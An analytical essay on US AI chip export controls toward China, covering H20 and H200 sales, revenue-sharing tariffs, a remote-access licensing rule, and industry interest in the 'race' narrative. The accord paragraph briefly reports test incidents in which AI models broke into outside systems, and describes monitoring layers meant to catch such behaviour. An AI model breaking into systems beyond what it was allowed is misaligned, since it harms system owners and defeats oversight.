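The Trump administration first tightened the controls, requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration reversed itself, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the permitted chips in China. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licences.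 It also brought in very little, since Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. By the measure in the export rules, the H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. A rule of January 2026 set the terms:

- The Commerce Department would consider each application separately, instead of presuming that it should refuse.
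- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went to China.
- A company could ship to China no more than half the volume of a chip that it sold to American customers.
- Buyers had to have procedures to keep the chips from military users.

The chips came from Taiwan and passed through the United States for testing, so the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off the market in China.

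The cap and the ban on military use are security measures, but the payment isn't. If an H200 is dangerous in Chinese hands, it is just as dangerous after Nvidia has paid the tariff. The money can't have been the main attraction for the government either, since sales of $10 billion would bring in $2.5 billion, about three hours of federal spending. Nvidia's earnings and the trade truce with Beijing were worth much more.

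There is also a strategic argument for selling chips to China. Transformer reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Six days before Trump's announcement, Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and now headed national security at Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee the opposite. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) argued that China intends to replace American chips whatever happens, so selling to it only fills the gap until its own are good enough. Chhabra thought relaxing the controls would come to look like "strategic folly".

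Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 partly supports both of them. Chinese officials evidently take the danger of dependence seriously, as Sacks would expect, but that also makes them unlikely to let the dependence last.

Rendall and colleagues cite the H200 decision as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. They are right about a race to build the strongest model, but Sacks defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which would include China depending on American chips. Selling chips to China can therefore be as ambitious as withholding them, if the US wants to be able to cut off the supply later.

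### The advisory, the accord and the remote-access rule

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Such a warning would be expected under all three aims, because it protects American models, helps to preserve the lead and defends the sales of American companies, whose terms of service restrict distillation. It is weaker evidence of a security aim than a programme to protect model weights would be, since losing the weights would be much worse.

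Three weeks later, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents in which companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are not doing what it intends. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board then receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

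This is a sensible design, and a company that followed it closely would probably be safer. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

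The government treated access to chips very differently. On November 15 the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access. It took effect four days later, while Trump and Xi were both in Shenzhen. A data centre now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The restriction applies wherever the company operates, so it covers a Chinese delivery firm's Brazilian subsidiary as well as a military contractor.

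The rule's official purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip limits by renting chips abroad. American chipmakers will lose some business as a result, so security or supremacy explains the rule better than commerce does. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. That is an odd detail to include in a press release, and it suggests that the departments did not all want the same thing.

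Within two months, the same administration used the accord to ask its own companies for a promise and the rule to require licences from companies that serve Chinese customers. This contrast is probably the most informative part of the record. The reason for it may be partly legal, because a president can already restrict exports but would need Congress to pass many domestic safety rules. But Trump hasn't asked Congress for them. On the first day of his second term, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Soon afterwards, the Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, and Rendall and colleagues note that this included most of the government's AI staff.

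### "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

On September 14, 2026, Trump responded to calls for a slowdown with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added that the United States was leading "China, and all others". *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) presents the slogan as a rejection of fears about AI. The slogan doesn't mention any danger from China, and it would apply equally if the closest competitor were an ally such as Canada.

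Other officials have spoken as though the danger were any other country's success. Bessent, who leads the talks with Beijing, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard, according to Transformer. Someone worried mainly about authoritarian rule would have no reason to object to a standard set by Canada or Japan. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI. At a discussion two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared the US to a superhero and China to a supervillain.

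Trump's remarks in November were less consistent. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Taken literally, this would allow a slowdown that ended in parity. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reports that on November 6 he praised the "riches" that AI brings. By November 19 his position was that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

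A president speaks to voters, investors and foreign leaders at once, so we can't infer the aim from any single remark. But the administration's actions match the September slogan better than the remark about guardrails. It has agreed to exchange information with China and set up a channel for incidents, but it hasn't offered any limit on American AI in return for a limit on China's.

| Measure | What it fits | What it does not fit |
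|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Security, because officials accepted commercial costs; supremacy, because they also aimed at the wider economy | A commercial policy |
| H20 and H200 sales, 2025–26 | A commercial policy; supremacy, if the purpose is to keep China dependent | A security policy of denying China powerful chips |
| Distillation advisory, September 2026 | All three | None of them |
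| White House Accord, September 2026 | A commercial policy or supremacy, because it leaves companies free to press ahead | A security policy that gives safety the force of law |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Security or supremacy | A purely commercial policy |

No single aim explains every row. The Biden administration's record looks like a security policy that defines security very broadly. The Trump administration's looks more like a pursuit of supremacy that is set aside when enough money or a trade deal is at stake. Its actions towards China include real security measures, but it has left out most of the measures that would constrain American companies.

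### What the controls have achieved

The controls have held back China's chips much more than its models. In late 2025 Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Writing for the Hudson Institute, Feith says the controls are much of the reason China's chips are falling further behind. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only four to eight months.

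The restrictions on chipmaking equipment may matter more than those on the chips themselves. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without the equipment restrictions, the Chinese government would probably have poured money into SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, which would have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after Taiwan's TSMC. Nobody can test this claim, but it is plausible, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and those machines, which are the size of a bus, are harder to smuggle than chips.

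Chips are harder to control, and better software can partly replace them. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found signs in Tencent's published code that it had used restricted Nvidia A100s for research, and showed that Chinese labs had trained leading models on weaker chips they could buy legally. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to smuggling through third countries and gains from more efficient algorithms. But American labs can use efficient algorithms too, and they have more chips to run them on, so efficiency doesn't make the controls useless.

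The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from the effect of a shortage of money. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The controls cause part of this gap by keeping Chinese companies from buying advanced chips. At a debate covered by IT Brief UK, a supporter of controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

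Critics say that the controls push China to innovate. Phenomenal World (2025) doubts that the controls have hindered Chinese companies more than they have spurred innovation, and Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes China's incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. Beijing wanted one long before 2022 and set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014. But the controls changed the behaviour of Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips and now had a reason to help Huawei improve its own. The controls are therefore probably more effective in the short run than in the long run.

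Cold War export controls are a similar warning. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which Western countries tried to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of restricted goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. In the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold it machine tools that helped make quieter submarine propellers.

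### Who bears the cost

An army needs far fewer chips than an economy. A few thousand smuggled processors would be enough to run targeting software or do a good deal of weapons research, but not to train a frontier model and serve it to hundreds of millions of people. US chip export controls are therefore better at slowing an industry than at disarming a military. Whether they are proportionate depends largely on where the danger comes from. Slowing AI labs makes sense if the danger is frontier models that can break into power grids, but if it is drones, the controls mostly fail to reduce it while restricting civilian uses of AI.

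If 2% of the chips China would otherwise buy went to its army and police, a blanket ban would keep 49 chips from civilians for every one it kept from the security forces. These civilian users include hospitals, universities and small companies. The harm to them is probably moderate for now, because they can use Chinese models that are some months behind, but they wait longer and pay more. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls have made AI development in China costlier and less certain.

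The harm from delay grows with the value of the technology. If medical AI came to save 100,000 lives a year in China, delaying it by eight months would lead to about 67,000 deaths. People who expect AI to transform medicine within a few years, as Amodei does, have to count these deaths when they argue for a lead of 12 to 24 months. They may answer that an authoritarian victory would do far more harm, which could be true, but the deaths from delay would be much more certain.

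Letting Chinese civilians rent computing power that American companies supervise might be less harmful. The owner of a data centre can see which customer is paying and can close the account, neither of which is possible once a chip is in Shenzhen. The remote-access rule allows such rentals in principle, through licences. If the government grants licences freely to hospitals and universities, the rule will be much easier to defend as a security measure than if it refuses nearly everyone, but the rule is too new for anyone to know which the government will do.

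US policy has hurt American companies less than critics feared. Steinfeld warned that it risked devastating the domestic chip industry. But in the same year that Nvidia took its charge on the H20, it became the first company worth more than $4 trillion, according to BizBeat's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang became a US-China middleman*.

### Who gains from the race story

The idea of a race with China is useful to many of the companies that promote it. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and colleagues, 2026), which treats technology companies as power brokers between the US and China, finds that the industry has invoked the race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer gives examples in an article based on the paper. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI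 would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the AI war.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. These companies also have plenty of chances to argue for merging the two. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Some arguments at the hearings made alternatives to the industry's preferred rules look unworkable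 or even anti-American.

But the industry disagrees about export controls. Nvidia sells chips, so it calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic supports tighter controls, which weaken the Chinese labs it competes with and may leave more chips for its own use. Each company says its policy would keep America ahead, but they can't both be right about selling H200s to China. Both positions serve the interests of the companies that hold them, so those interests don't show which company is right.

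A company's interest in a claim affects how much to trust its word. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI company would warn that China was about to overtake America if this were true, and an 80% chance that it would do so if this were false. Someone who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should raise that only to 53% after hearing the warning. If the warning came from an independent tester, and those chances were 90% and 20%, the figure would rise to 82%. A company's motive matters much less when it offers evidence that outsiders can check, such as a list of software flaws that its model found.

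A company's actions are also more convincing than its lobbying when they cost it money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Chhabra says it was the only frontier developer to do so. Anthropic gave up paying customers, though the decision also made distillation harder.

Critics of the race story have interests and connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for two of the research groups that, according to Transformer, shaped Biden's policy on chips. That doesn't make its reporting wrong. Lawfare notes that technology executives have used rivalry with China to resist regulation and antitrust cases, but also that there are justifiable security arguments for export controls and investment limits. Commercial motives, such as a chipmaker's profits or a lab's wish for weaker competitors, don't reduce the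 danger of chip smuggling or of a model that can attack power grids falling into hostile hands.
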